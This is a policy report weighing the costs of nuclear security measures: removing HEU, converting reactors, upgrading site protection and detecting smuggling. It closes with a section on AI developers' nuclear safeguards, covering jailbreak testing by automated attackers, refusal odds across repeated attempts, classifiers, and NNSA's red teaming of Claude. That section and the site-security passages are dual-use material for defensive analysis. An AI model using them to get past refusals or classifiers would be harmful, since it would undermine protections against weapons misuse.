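The budget gives only a rough idea of what the Venezuelan operation cost. NNSA's removal programme received $37.7 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), which also paid for work in other countries and for standing teams. The operation probably cost the programme well under that amount, although Savannah River and the foreign partners had their own costs.

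Removing the HEU from Venezuela was easy in one respect, since nobody was using the reactor and its owner needed no new fuel. Kazakhstan's Institute of Nuclear Physics wanted to keep its reactor running, so American and Kazakh engineers had to develop a denser fuel and convert the reactor before the last HEU could leave. The new fuel made the reactor more capable, according to The Times of Central Asia. The partners removed or diluted more than 200 kg of HEU in all, and their cooperation lasted over two decades.

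Many countries gave up their HEU over several shipments. When Uzbekistan shipped out its last 5 kg, NNSA announced that it was the eighth shipment since 2004. The early shipments were larger, but only the last one left the country with no HEU to steal.

### What the totals show

Between 1996 and May 2026, NNSA and its partners removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium. That is nearly 300 times the IAEA's 25 kg benchmark for one uranium device, but only about 0.4 percent of the world's HEU and separated plutonium, most of which belongs to the large nuclear powers. Neither comparison measures the reduction in risk, which depends more on how poorly a site is secured than on how much material it holds.

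The number of places cleared is more informative, because a thief cannot steal material from a place that has none. By 2018, 32 countries and Taiwan had given up all their weapons-usable material.

Medical isotope production is another clear success. In 2004, six producers used an estimated 85 kg of HEU a year, and large producers told GAO that switching to other material would be difficult and costly. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024) reported that all the major producers of molybdenum-99, the most widely used isotope in diagnostic scans, had switched to HALEU. This ended a steady civilian demand for fresh HEU.

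The Department of Energy's best-known figure is harder to interpret. Its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports that, by the end of fiscal 2025, the department had converted 111 research reactors and isotope facilities or confirmed that they had shut down. A reactor counts as converted once operators load the first low-enriched assembly, even if HEU stays in the core for years. Most of the more recent additions were closures. Between 2009 and 2014 the programme recorded 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns, and the 2016 National Academies review found that very few of the shutdowns resulted from efforts to minimize HEU. Most of the reactors closed because they were obsolete, had no work to do or cost too much. A closure still removes a target if the fuel leaves, but the conversion programme usually had little influence on the decision to close.

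Progress has also slowed. The programme had dealt with about 90 facilities by early 2015 and added about two a year over the following decade, down from more than four a year between 2009 and 2014. In early 2015 the department planned to deal with 200 reactors by 2035. Going from 111 to 200 by then would take about nine a year, although the department may since have changed its list.

Removals show the same trend. By the end of 2014, the three American programmes had removed about 5,200 kg and planned to remove another 2,300 kg by 2022. Four years after that deadline, the total was still slightly below the planned 7,500 kg. NNSA's 2024 report listed just over 49 kg of HEU among its recent removals, and the target for 2027 is 15 kg.

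### What the work has cost

Early conversions were cheap. GAO found that the conversion programme spent about $139 million between 1978 and 2003, at 2003 prices. By 2004, 39 reactors had converted or begun to convert, or about $3.6 million for each reactor. More than half the money, $79 million, went on developing new fuels that many reactors could share. Studies of individual reactors cost $37 million, and the rest went on medical isotopes and assistance to Russia.

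Converting an additional reactor cost even less where a suitable type of fuel already existed. A separate Department of Energy programme converted 11 American university reactors between 1984 and 2000 for a total of about $10 million. Each conversion cost between $400,000 and $1.6 million, mainly for making the fuel.

In 2004 the Department of Energy nevertheless estimated that each further conversion of this kind in the United States would cost $5 million to $10 million. The State Department objected that the responsible office tended to exaggerate costs to avoid pressure to spend money on conversions. When GAO asked for the basis of the estimate, an Energy official said no documentation supported it.

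Conversion received $143.2 million in fiscal 2026, about as much as in its first 25 years combined, before adjusting for inflation.

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Planned for 2031 | Other work in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor conversion and uranium supply | $143.2 million | $117.8 million | $138.4 million | Recovering uranium from scrap, producing HALEU for power reactors, advising on new reactor designs |
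| Nuclear material removal and elimination | $37.7 million | $68.9 million | $52.7 million | Mobile teams and their exercises, equipment for moving used fuel, eliminating sensitive equipment at closed reactors |

Dividing these budgets by the results gives misleading unit costs, because much of the money pays for other things. The $68.9 million requested for removal, divided by the 15 kg due to be removed or confirmed as disposed of in 2027, comes to $4.6 million per kilogram. The 2026 conversion budget, divided by the recent pace of two facilities a year, comes to about $70 million per facility.

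The conversion budget line now also serves the American nuclear power industry. In 2027 it is due to pay for sending 900 kg of uranium scrap from a weapons plant in Tennessee to a private company and for producing up to 1.5 tons of HALEU for advanced reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) warned that HALEU supply may fall short of demand in the near term, so pressure for this work is likely to continue. The work contributes at most indirectly to preventing nuclear terrorism, except where technicians make the HALEU by diluting HEU.

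Much of the removal budget pays for readiness. NNSA maintains a Mobile Uranium Facility and a Mobile Plutonium Facility, each with a specialised team that can travel to a country, stabilise its material and pack it for transport. Exercises cost money even in years when nobody calls on the teams. The $31.2 million increase for 2027 also pays for casks, cranes and containers to remove used fuel at short notice, and for sending a machine to Norway to dilute the country's remaining HEU. If the equipment works, later removals may cost less, so it makes no sense to charge its full cost to the 15 kg.

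The 2027 cut in conversion funding is also smaller than it looks, because Congress gave the programme more than requested in 2026 for converting the American high-performance reactors, and NNSA will spend the extra money during 2027.

A comparison with AI controls requires a cost per percent of risk removed, but even a careful breakdown of these budgets would give only a cost per reactor or per kilogram. The risk removed depends on how easily a thief could have taken the material, which the Department of Energy does not report. The 2016 National Academies review recommended that the department at least publish conversions and shutdowns separately, along with the reduction in HEU held at reactor sites.

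### The delayed American reactors

Most of the American research reactors that still use HEU are high-performance reactors with small cores that produce very intense neutron beams. No fuel on the market can replace their HEU. Two of these high-performance reactors are at universities (the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri) and three are at government laboratories.

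In May 2004 the US energy secretary promised to convert every American civilian research reactor to low-enriched uranium by 2013. The plan depended on a new fuel made from an alloy of uranium and molybdenum. One version, with particles of the alloy spread through aluminium, failed in radiation tests. Engineers moved on to solid sheets of the alloy, but hadn't worked out how to make them in a factory. The programme had to reset its plans in 2009, and by 2016 it expected to convert the last of these reactors in 2032.

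The National Academies blamed the managers for some of the delay, saying that fuel designers had not involved manufacturers early enough and that nobody independent was reviewing the technical work. Progress since then has been slow. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* that preliminary designs for the alloy fuel were complete. Engineers were still presenting work on its design, testing and safety at an American Nuclear Society (2025) conference the following June.

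As a compromise, the 2016 review also proposed that some reactors switch from weapon-grade fuel to less enriched HEU until the new fuel was ready (Reif, 2016, *Interim Step on HEU Reactors Proposed*). This would have reduced the use of the most dangerous material sooner, but each of those reactors would have needed an extra conversion.

Converting these five reactors probably reduces risk less per dollar than removing HEU from a poorly guarded site abroad. Still, a few high-performance reactors account for most of the HEU that civilian reactors consume each year, and several European ones are waiting for a similar fuel. The United States is also in a weak position to ask other owners to give up HEU while its own laboratories use it.

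### Why the remaining material is harder to remove

The National Academies wrote in 2016 that most of the easy conversions were finished or under way. In 2024 they counted about 85 facilities still using HEU, 56 of them in Russia. American and Russian scientists had converted one Russian reactor in 2014 and established that most of the others could be converted. They planned to work on four more, but the projects stopped when relations between the two governments deteriorated. Russia has also left the programme that returned more than 2,200 kg of Russian-supplied HEU from other countries.

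A low-power reactor can run for decades on its original fuel, so a threat to stop supplying HEU gives its operator no reason to convert. In 2004, 20 foreign reactors that used American HEU could already have converted, but 14 had no plans to do so because their owners either lacked the money or did not want to spend it. A second GAO report that year found that reactor operators in 11 of 23 countries had not agreed to return all their American HEU, partly because of the cost of conversion.

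Used fuel can be hard to dispose of even when everyone agrees that it should be removed. It is intensely radioactive, needs special casks and often has no permanent repository. American states also limit how much foreign fuel the federal government may bring in. The machine bound for Norway can help by turning such material into a less attractive form of waste in the country that holds it. South Africa and Belarus, which each have hundreds of kilograms of excess HEU, present a larger problem. The National Academies describe the obstacles there as political and economic as well as technical.

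### Iran's missing uranium

The largest uncertainty concerns Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025 and began another campaign in 2026. *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, dates the start of the second campaign to 28 February.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), that estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the first bombing began, and the agency said in its September 2026 report that it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. In July 2026 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities.

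By November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing started, or whether it held nuclear material. On 18 November, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) quoted Grossi as saying that Iran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded access, but inspectors had still not verified the stock.

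Most governments worry mainly that Iran itself will make a weapon from the uranium. The risk that terrorists will get it is separate and harder to judge. Iran presumably guards the material closely, but bombing and moving it in a hurry can disrupt records and guard forces, and without inspections no outsider could tell if some of it disappeared. The stock is about 29 times the amount NNSA plans to deal with in 2027. NNSA already has mobile teams that train with the US military to pack and remove such material, so a larger budget would not get it out while Iran refuses access.

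### Which obstacles money can remove

| Remaining case | Main obstacle | What extra money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with a long-lasting supply of HEU | Cost, and no reason to change | Buy the new fuel and offer compensation |
| Used fuel with no disposal route | Lack of equipment and repositories | Build mobile processing machines and casks |
| American high-performance reactors | Unfinished fuel development | Fund more tests and reserve designs, but not skip years of testing |
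| South Africa and Belarus | Mixed political, economic and technical problems | Help once a government is willing |
| Russian reactors | The end of cooperation | Very little at present |
| Iran's stock | No access | Nothing until there is an agreement |

Funding has led to reactor conversion before where cost was the only obstacle. In 2004, six American university reactors could have switched to existing low-enriched uranium fuel, and their operators told GAO they would do so as soon as the Department of Energy paid for it. Officials at the US nuclear regulator said funding was the only reason for the delay. The University of Wisconsin's reactor, one of the six, converted fully in 2009.

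Money probably can't help much in the countries with the most material. Russia has about two-thirds of the facilities still using HEU, and Iran has the least transparent stock. In both countries, a diplomatic opening would do more than a larger budget, although NNSA needs enough money in reserve to act quickly when an opening comes, as it did in Venezuela.

### Is the replacement fuel safe?

The case for conversion depends on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent being of little use to a bomb-maker. In 2024 the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp and colleagues disputed this in *Science*, arguing that uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent could be used in a weapon without further enrichment, and that some planned power reactors would hold enough of it. They called for a new official review and a lower enrichment limit for power reactor fuel.

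One reply is that a thief would have to take far more HALEU than HEU and then handle a much larger and heavier device. GAO's 2004 report reflected the traditional view that low-enriched uranium "would be very difficult to use in nuclear weapons". NNSA argues in *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* that HALEU helps prevent proliferation by reducing the world's reliance on weapons-grade HEU.

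Both replies are convincing for research reactors but weaker for power reactors. A small research reactor needs a modest amount of HALEU, and without conversion it would use HEU, which is more dangerous. A new commercial reactor replaces no HEU, so its fuel adds to the world's stock of potentially useful material, and in much larger amounts. Nuclear News reported in *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (2026) that the shipment NNSA was announcing contained 1.7 tons of HALEU from a single Japanese facility. NNSA's material programme expects to have made more than seven tons available to industry by the end of fiscal 2027.

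If Kemp and colleagues are right, stores of that size need much stronger protection than current rules require. The physical protection convention never puts HALEU in Category I, however much a site holds. The cost of guarding it would then weaken the case for the HALEU supply work in NNSA's conversion budget, but would hardly change the case for converting research reactors.

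## What do better guards, barriers and accounting buy?

Most of the world's fissile material won't be removed any time soon, because governments want it for weapons, naval fuel or research. They can lower the risk of theft through material protection upgrades, which improve guards, barriers, sensors, access rules and accounting at the sites that hold it. Unlike with removal, the material stays on site and could still be stolen.

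### How an upgrade stops a thief

To stop outsiders, a site needs sensors that detect them, barriers that delay them and guards who arrive before they leave. In an invented example, thieves need 12 minutes after the first alarm to reach the material and get away, but the guards need 15 minutes to respond, so the thieves escape. Moving the guards close enough to arrive in eight minutes could change the outcome, as could a stronger vault. GAO reported in 2020 that NNSA planned to spend $1 million on moving the guards' building at one Russian site for this reason.

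The guards must also defeat the attackers. If they have a 90 percent chance of arriving in time and a 50 percent chance of then winning the fight, the site stops 45 percent of attacks. Raising the chance of arriving in time to 99 percent would increase that to just under 50 percent, while raising the chance of winning to 80 percent would increase it to 72 percent. Spending therefore helps most when it improves the weakest component, and a count of new fences and cameras doesn't show which component is weakest.

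Fences do little to stop an employee with a valid badge. Insiders carried out or assisted every theft of HEU or plutonium whose circumstances are known, according to *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn, 2010). Sites guard against insiders with background checks, rules against entering a vault alone, seals on containers and radiation detectors at exits. These measures can also fail. A bank in Northern Ireland required two senior officers to open its vault, so robbers kidnapped both officers' families.

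Accounting means measuring the material regularly and comparing the result with the records. It matters most at plants that process material in bulk, where almost all the known thefts took place. Nearly all the stolen HEU and plutonium that police later seized came from owners who had never noticed it was missing.

### The Pelindaba break-in

In November 2007, two teams of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site that held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. According to Bunn, one team got through a 10,000-volt fence and past the intrusion detectors without setting off an alarm. They reached the emergency control centre and shot a worker there. The site's first warning came when someone in the centre called for help. The team reportedly spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter without meeting the security force, then left the way they had come. The other team clashed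 with guards but never got in.

The attackers at Pelindaba got through the fence undetected, and guards did not reach them even after the call for help. The attackers' familiarity with the site's equipment strongly suggests that they had inside information. The security manager, two guards and a shift supervisor resigned or lost their jobs. As of 2010 nobody had identified the attackers, so it was unclear whether they had come for the uranium. They never breached the inner defences around it, which might have held. But barriers only delay attackers until guards arrive, and 45 minutes was not long enough for the guards to reach them.

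Wealthy countries have had failures too. In early 2010, peace activists climbed a chain-link fence at Kleine Brogel, a Belgian air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons. They walked around for about 90 minutes until a lone guard stopped them, though they did not reach the weapons storage area. The same group had entered the base three months earlier. In 2008, a US Air Force panel had warned that most such sites in Europe needed significantly more resources.

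### The Russian programme

The largest test of material protection upgrades took place in Russia and other former Soviet states. Soviet nuclear security had depended on closed borders, KGB surveillance and privileged treatment for nuclear workers, and much of this collapsed with the Soviet Union in 1991. Bunn describes fences with gaping holes, buildings with no detector to catch someone carrying out bomb material in a briefcase, and guards who left their posts in the late 1990s to look for food in the forest.

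The US Department of Energy began working with Russia in 1993 to secure nuclear material. By February 2000 it had identified 332 buildings in the region that needed security systems and had installed them in 113, most of which held small amounts of material, according to GAO. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported in 2003 that the new systems were helping to protect 32 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material. In another report that year, GAO attributed the slow progress to Russia's refusal to let Americans into many sites. The work sped up after the American and Russian presidents agreed on a joint initiative in 2005. By September 2009 the partners had finished upgrades at 210 of the roughly 250 buildings that, by Bunn's count, held fissile material.

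These totals are a poor measure of how well the material is protected. In 2007 GAO found that the department counted some buildings as secured after only limited upgrades. Russia also kept the programme entirely out of major facilities in three closed cities, which had produced material for weapons.

By September 2006 the United States had spent about $1.3 billion on security upgrades for 139 buildings, or nearly $10 million each. Almost $500 million of this went on training, regulations and other general work, so the upgrades cost about $6 million per building. Improvements at 62 storage and handling sites for nuclear warheads cost just under $800 million more, or about $13 million per site. These figures exclude the cost of guards, which Russia paid.

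Bunn concluded in 2010 that the risk of nuclear theft in Russia had fallen to a fraction of its level a decade earlier. The security upgrades explain only part of the drop. Over the same period the Russian economy recovered, the security services regained their strength, and the war in Chechnya weakened the rebels most capable of a large attack. Nobody has established how much each factor contributed. The best evidence that the upgrades helped is that they closed obvious gaps, such as exits without radiation detectors.

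Protection against insiders improved less. In 2010 many facilities still used wax or lead seals that were easy to fake. Some had paper records for thousands of containers but had never measured what was inside them.

Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine. NNSA had expected to continue helping until January 2018. GAO later reviewed the 25 Russian sites where NNSA had been working and found that it had completed many but not all of its projects. Work was about 90 percent complete at one site and less so at others, and NNSA's records had too many gaps to calculate an overall figure. At one site, contractors had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. NNSA had already committed the money for the new guards' building and a $300,000 update to alarm software elsewhere on the same site,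 but Russia withdrew before signing the agreements.

Few Americans have visited the sites since then, and NNSA's last direct assessments mostly date from 2014 or earlier. Independent experts told GAO that Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was probably not protecting adequately against insiders. Their view was an informed guess. Russia has the world's largest stock, at least 617 tons of HEU and 120 tons of plutonium according to a 2013 study.

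### Why protection decays

Some of the cameras and monitoring equipment that the United States supplied in the early years were obsolete by the time cooperation ended. A site has to maintain and replace such equipment, train new staff and test whether the whole system still works. Bunn cites a 2006 visit by GAO investigators to four civilian nuclear facilities in Russia. Staff at three of them feared they could not afford the upkeep once American funding stopped. Large plants could pay for it from their revenue, but small research institutes often had little revenue.

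NNSA tried to prepare the Russian sites by rating them on seven elements of upkeep, including maintenance, training, cost planning and testing. GAO compared the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with those in its 2010 review and found about half as many low ratings and about 50 percent more high ones. Many sites still had some low ratings. The ratings measured how well a site was organised to maintain its security system, which is only indirect evidence of whether the site could stop a thief.

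Staff can undermine a security upgrade even when the equipment works. Russian guards sometimes switched off detectors because the false alarms annoyed them, and workers left security doors open. In 2003 the security chief at Seversk, one of Russia's largest HEU and plutonium plants, reported that guards there routinely patrolled without ammunition. Eugene Habiger, a former security chief at the US Department of Energy, told Bunn that "good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". The split is a rule of thumb, but if it is even roughly right, buying equipment is the easier part of the job.

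A $10 million upgrade that lasts ten years costs $1 million a year, before maintenance and guards' wages. The hypothetical removal in the previous section cost the same per year and also saved the owner money on guards. At those prices, removal is the better buy where the owner will agree to it, and an upgrade makes most sense where removal is impossible or years away.

### What the whole job would cost

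Weinzierl (2004), in *The Cost of Living*, estimated that securing all the nuclear material in the former Soviet Union would cost about $21 billion. The estimate used an earlier assessment of how far 14 initiatives had progressed by early 2003, and the $4.1 billion the United States had spent on them between 1992 and 2002. If further spending bought progress at the same rate, finishing would cost another $17.2 billion. Weinzierl acknowledged that this would be too high if the early money had mainly paid for groundwork, and too low if the easiest tasks had been done first.

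Guards and fences make up a fairly small part of such totals. The earlier studies that Weinzierl cites estimated that better security at Russian facilities would cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion, compared with up to $9 billion for dealing with excess plutonium and up to $11 billion for HEU. By 2006, the United States had spent roughly $2.1 billion on Russian buildings and warhead sites, which was near the bottom of the range for security.

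Weinzierl also estimated that securing the rest of the world's stocks would cost only about $600 million if every country cooperated. The estimate uses unit costs from the former Soviet Union, including $5.85 million per ton of HEU. At that rate, protecting 25 kg would cost about $146,000, but securing an average building in the Russian programme cost nearly $10 million. A building needs sensors and strong doors whether it holds kilograms or tons, so pricing by weight greatly understates the cost of protecting small stocks. Weinzierl considered the estimate optimistic because countries such as Pakistan and North Korea might refuse to cooperate or demand large payments.

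Using the cost per site in Russia, Bunn later estimated that similar security for all the world's nuclear weapons and fissile material would initially cost $4 billion to $8 billion, much of which the host countries should pay. This excludes guards and other running costs. For many facilities, effective security would cost 2 to 3 percent of the annual operating budget, but for a small research reactor the share could be much larger.

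Bunn's estimate can be used to calculate a rough cost per percent of risk removed. If a programme of this size halved the risk of nuclear terrorism, as in the example where upgrades cut the ten-year probability from 29 to 14 percent, the initial cost would be $80 million to $160 million per percent. Spread over ten years, that is $8 million to $16 million a year. The result depends on the assumed halving and is an average over weak and well-guarded sites.

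### Stronger attackers and closed doors

Regulators set a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Bunn argued that every site in the world with fissile material should be able to defeat at least a modest group of well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, a well-placed insider, and thieves with uniforms and forged papers.

A security system can work as its designers intended and still be too weak for newer threats. In 2001 GAO reported that the upgrades in Russia aimed to stop single employees or small criminal groups and were less stringent than American systems. Three years later, 32 attackers with machine guns, explosives and rocket-propelled grenades seized a school in the Russian town of Beslan. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget request for 2027 adds drones and AI to the developments that nuclear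 security must address.

Bunn's concern about Pakistan in 2010 was the strength of the possible attackers. The country had a small stockpile under heavy guard, including a dedicated security force of 1,000. But in January 2009 hundreds of fighters had attacked a paramilitary base near the Afghan border, and members of the president's guard had earlier helped al Qaeda in two attempts to assassinate him. Bunn thought no plausible security upgrade could make the risk of theft low unless Pakistan also reduced extremists' ability to organise large attacks and recruit insiders. Spending on ordinary counterterrorism may therefore be some of the most useful spending on nuclear security there.

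The United States also has trouble funding security in the places that most need it. Pakistan accepted some help but would not let American experts visit its nuclear sites, and as of 2010 India had rejected cooperation. Since fiscal 2015, Congress has largely barred NNSA from paying for new security work in Russia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver, and GAO found that Russia had set conditions for cooperation that the United States would not meet. Some experts thought the two countries might still be able to hold training and technical exchanges, which would cost little but require political agreement.

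The United States had more scope to spend on research reactors in other countries. By 2010, security had been upgraded at nearly all the HEU-fuelled reactors in developing and former communist countries that had fallen short of IAEA recommendations, although some of the upgrades would not have stopped a capable attack. Wealthy countries can pay for their own security, yet some had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities. The United States could only try to persuade these countries to improve security, which takes officials' time more than money.

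### The current American budget

NNSA's International Nuclear Security programme pays for most of this work abroad. The table compares it with two related NNSA programmes and the cost of protecting the American nuclear weapons complex. The last figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Main purpose |
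|---|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear Security | $86.0 million | $61.0 million | Preventing theft and sabotage at nuclear sites abroad |
| Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence | $181.3 million | $136.5 million | Helping other countries catch smugglers |
| Radiological Security | $258.0 million | $193.1 million | Removing and protecting material for dirty bombs, much of it in the United States |
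| Defense Nuclear Security | $1,245.4 million | $1,305.8 million | Protecting American weapons sites |

The Department of Energy says the 29 percent cut to International Nuclear Security will not reduce the work planned for 2027. Congress provided more than NNSA requested for 2026, and NNSA will use the extra money to begin projects that continue into 2027. That money explains the 2027 cut but not the budgets planned for later years, which rise only from $62.2 million in 2028 to $66.0 million in 2031. The programme had about $85 million available in 2025, including $20 million left over from earlier years. Under these plans, the budget will stay well below its recent level after the extra money runs out, unless Congress adds more.

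Only part of this money goes towards preventing the theft of fissile material. The programme also helps American companies design security into reactors for export, and works with other countries to prevent sabotage at nuclear power plants. NNSA says it will focus its upgrades on the most dangerous material and ask partner countries to pay a larger share.

In 2026, the United States spent more than fourteen times as much on protecting its own weapons complex as on International Nuclear Security. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because the domestic budget covers guards' wages and the protection of finished weapons and secrets, while foreign governments pay most of the running costs at their own sites. Still, thieves tend to look for the weakest site, so another $10 million would probably prevent more theft at a poorly guarded foreign site than at an American one, if the foreign government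 allowed the work.

In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed about $305 million less than NNSA had requested for its whole nonproliferation account. The committee said the reductions were meant to make other countries less dependent on the United States in the long term. Making owners responsible for upkeep is sensible, since American aid can end abruptly, as it did in Russia. But the Russian research institutes that struggled to pay for maintenance show the danger of withdrawing support before owners can afford to take over.

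### Catching smugglers after a theft

If thieves get fissile material out of a site, police and border guards have another chance to intercept it. In 2006, for example, police in Georgia arrested a Russian man with 79.5 grams of HEU who claimed to have kilograms more for sale. The United States spends more than twice as much on helping other countries detect smuggling as it does on its International Nuclear Security program, even though material is easier to protect than to recover once stolen.

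For years NNSA mainly installed radiation portal monitors, large detectors that vehicles or people pass through at ports and official border crossings. Intelligence now indicates that most seizures happen in targeted operations and police investigations, between official crossings or deep inside a country. The Department of Energy reports that equipping these operations typically costs 20 percent as much as installing portal monitors, and that the equipment costs less to maintain, so NNSA now prioritizes working with police forces.

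At these costs, equipment for police and border patrols is the better buy if it stops more than a fifth as much smuggling as a portal monitor. Seizure records suggest that it does, but they aren't proof. Police may find more material because they act on tips, which they would get with or without new detectors. Portal monitors may also prevent smuggling without catching anyone, by forcing smugglers onto slower and riskier routes. Removing the monitors would reopen the easy routes, so the figures are a stronger argument for buying fewer new ones than for shutting down existing ones.

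The department credits its approach with the seizure of dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material. "Nuclear material" includes natural and low-enriched uranium, so the total does not measure how much a terrorist could have used in a bomb.

In Bunn's model, black-market purchases account for 30 percent of the chance that a group acquires a weapon or material. A measure that made only those purchases 10 percent less likely to succeed would reduce the total risk by 3 percent, or by less if the group turned to theft instead. Smuggling detection could reduce the risk by more, because a group that steals its own material must also move it undetected.

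## What do AI developers' nuclear controls consist of, and what do they cost?

AI developers act mainly on the device-making stage of a plot, by limiting the help their models give. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that the same physics underlies power reactors and weapons. A blanket ban on nuclear topics would be simple, but it would shut out engineering students and doctors along with the rare person planning an attack.

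### From training data to closed accounts

The earliest control is data filtering, in which the developer removes selected text from the training data before training a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) lists filtering among the possible nuclear safeguards, but notes that its effectiveness is still an open research question. Prompts cannot extract a fact the model never learned, although a model with a search engine may find it online. Filtering too broadly would also remove ordinary reactor physics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with those models, describes data filtering only in general terms and does not mention nuclear text.

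The next control is refusal training, which rewards the model for answers that follow the developer's rules, including rules about what to decline. Users try to get around refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model break its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model against automated attackers that adjust their approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

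That standard is demanding. A model that refuses 99 percent of the time will refuse all of 100 independent attempts only 37 percent of the time. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the model will refuse all five 95 percent of the time, although the user may then open another account. Closing accounts therefore makes refusals more effective. OpenAI also trains its model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

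Classifiers run while people use the model. When one detects a dangerous request, the developer can block the answer, flag the conversation for review or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sending questions on some sensitive topics to its next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Before release, developers also evaluate what a model can do. Anthropic tests several versions, including "helpful-only" ones without refusal training, because refusals could hide a dangerous ability. The strongest evaluations directly measure uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours for a difficult design task. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, although experts did not broadly agree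 that any single plan was likely to succeed. Anthropic has not published a nuclear equivalent of this trial.

### What the companies commit to

In February 2026, Anthropic's highest weapons threshold still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The company judged, mainly from biological tests, that Opus 4.6 did not reach it. It left nuclear evaluations to NNSA, which gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results.

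Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, now sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as an example of a dangerous field, but Anthropic says its evaluations for that threshold will focus on AI research for now. The September system card lists evaluations for chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others, but none for nuclear risk. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published in November, highlights cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

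Anthropic may be doing nuclear work that these documents do not describe. Its scaling policy covers only the risks it considers most catastrophic, and it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require large developers to publish how they assess serious harms, including nuclear ones. For now, the company's public commitments are much more specific on biology than on nuclear weapons.

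OpenAI's priorities are similar. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* lists biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities when describing how far models have advanced since the company first published its safety framework. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra used prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The general refusal training and classifiers may also stop dangerous nuclear requests, but these results do not show how often.

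The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests that strengthening security at nuclear facilities may deserve more effort than testing AI models for nuclear knowledge, because an attacker's main obstacle is access to material. AI companies have an interest in this conclusion, since governments and site owners would pay for the added security, but most nuclear specialists agree that material is the main obstacle.

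### Why nuclear evaluations need cleared experts

To judge whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous, an evaluator has to know whether it is correct. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and a detailed answer key would help a bomb-maker. An evaluator without a security clearance might mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or miss an accurate detail that matters. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 system card that restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might misuse a model and which abilities would help them.

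The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has experts with security clearances, began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, trying to make it produce dangerous answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

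In a national security memorandum in late 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. He asked NNSA to develop automated evaluations, an interface for human testers and secure ways to move companies' models to government facilities. Axios questioned whether such partnerships with AI companies would survive the change of administration. NNSA was still evaluating Anthropic's models in February 2026, and its 2027 budget request includes more such work.

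This arrangement protects secrets but makes the controls hard to improve. If NNSA tells a company only that a model performed worse than the last one, engineers may not know which answers to fix. Outsiders cannot check the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to build a shared industry understanding of threats and evaluations, and the Forum hopes to design tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Such tests could cover theft and sabotage more easily than weapon design.

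### The classifier Anthropic built with NNSA

The most detailed public example of a nuclear control is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that could screen conversations in real time.

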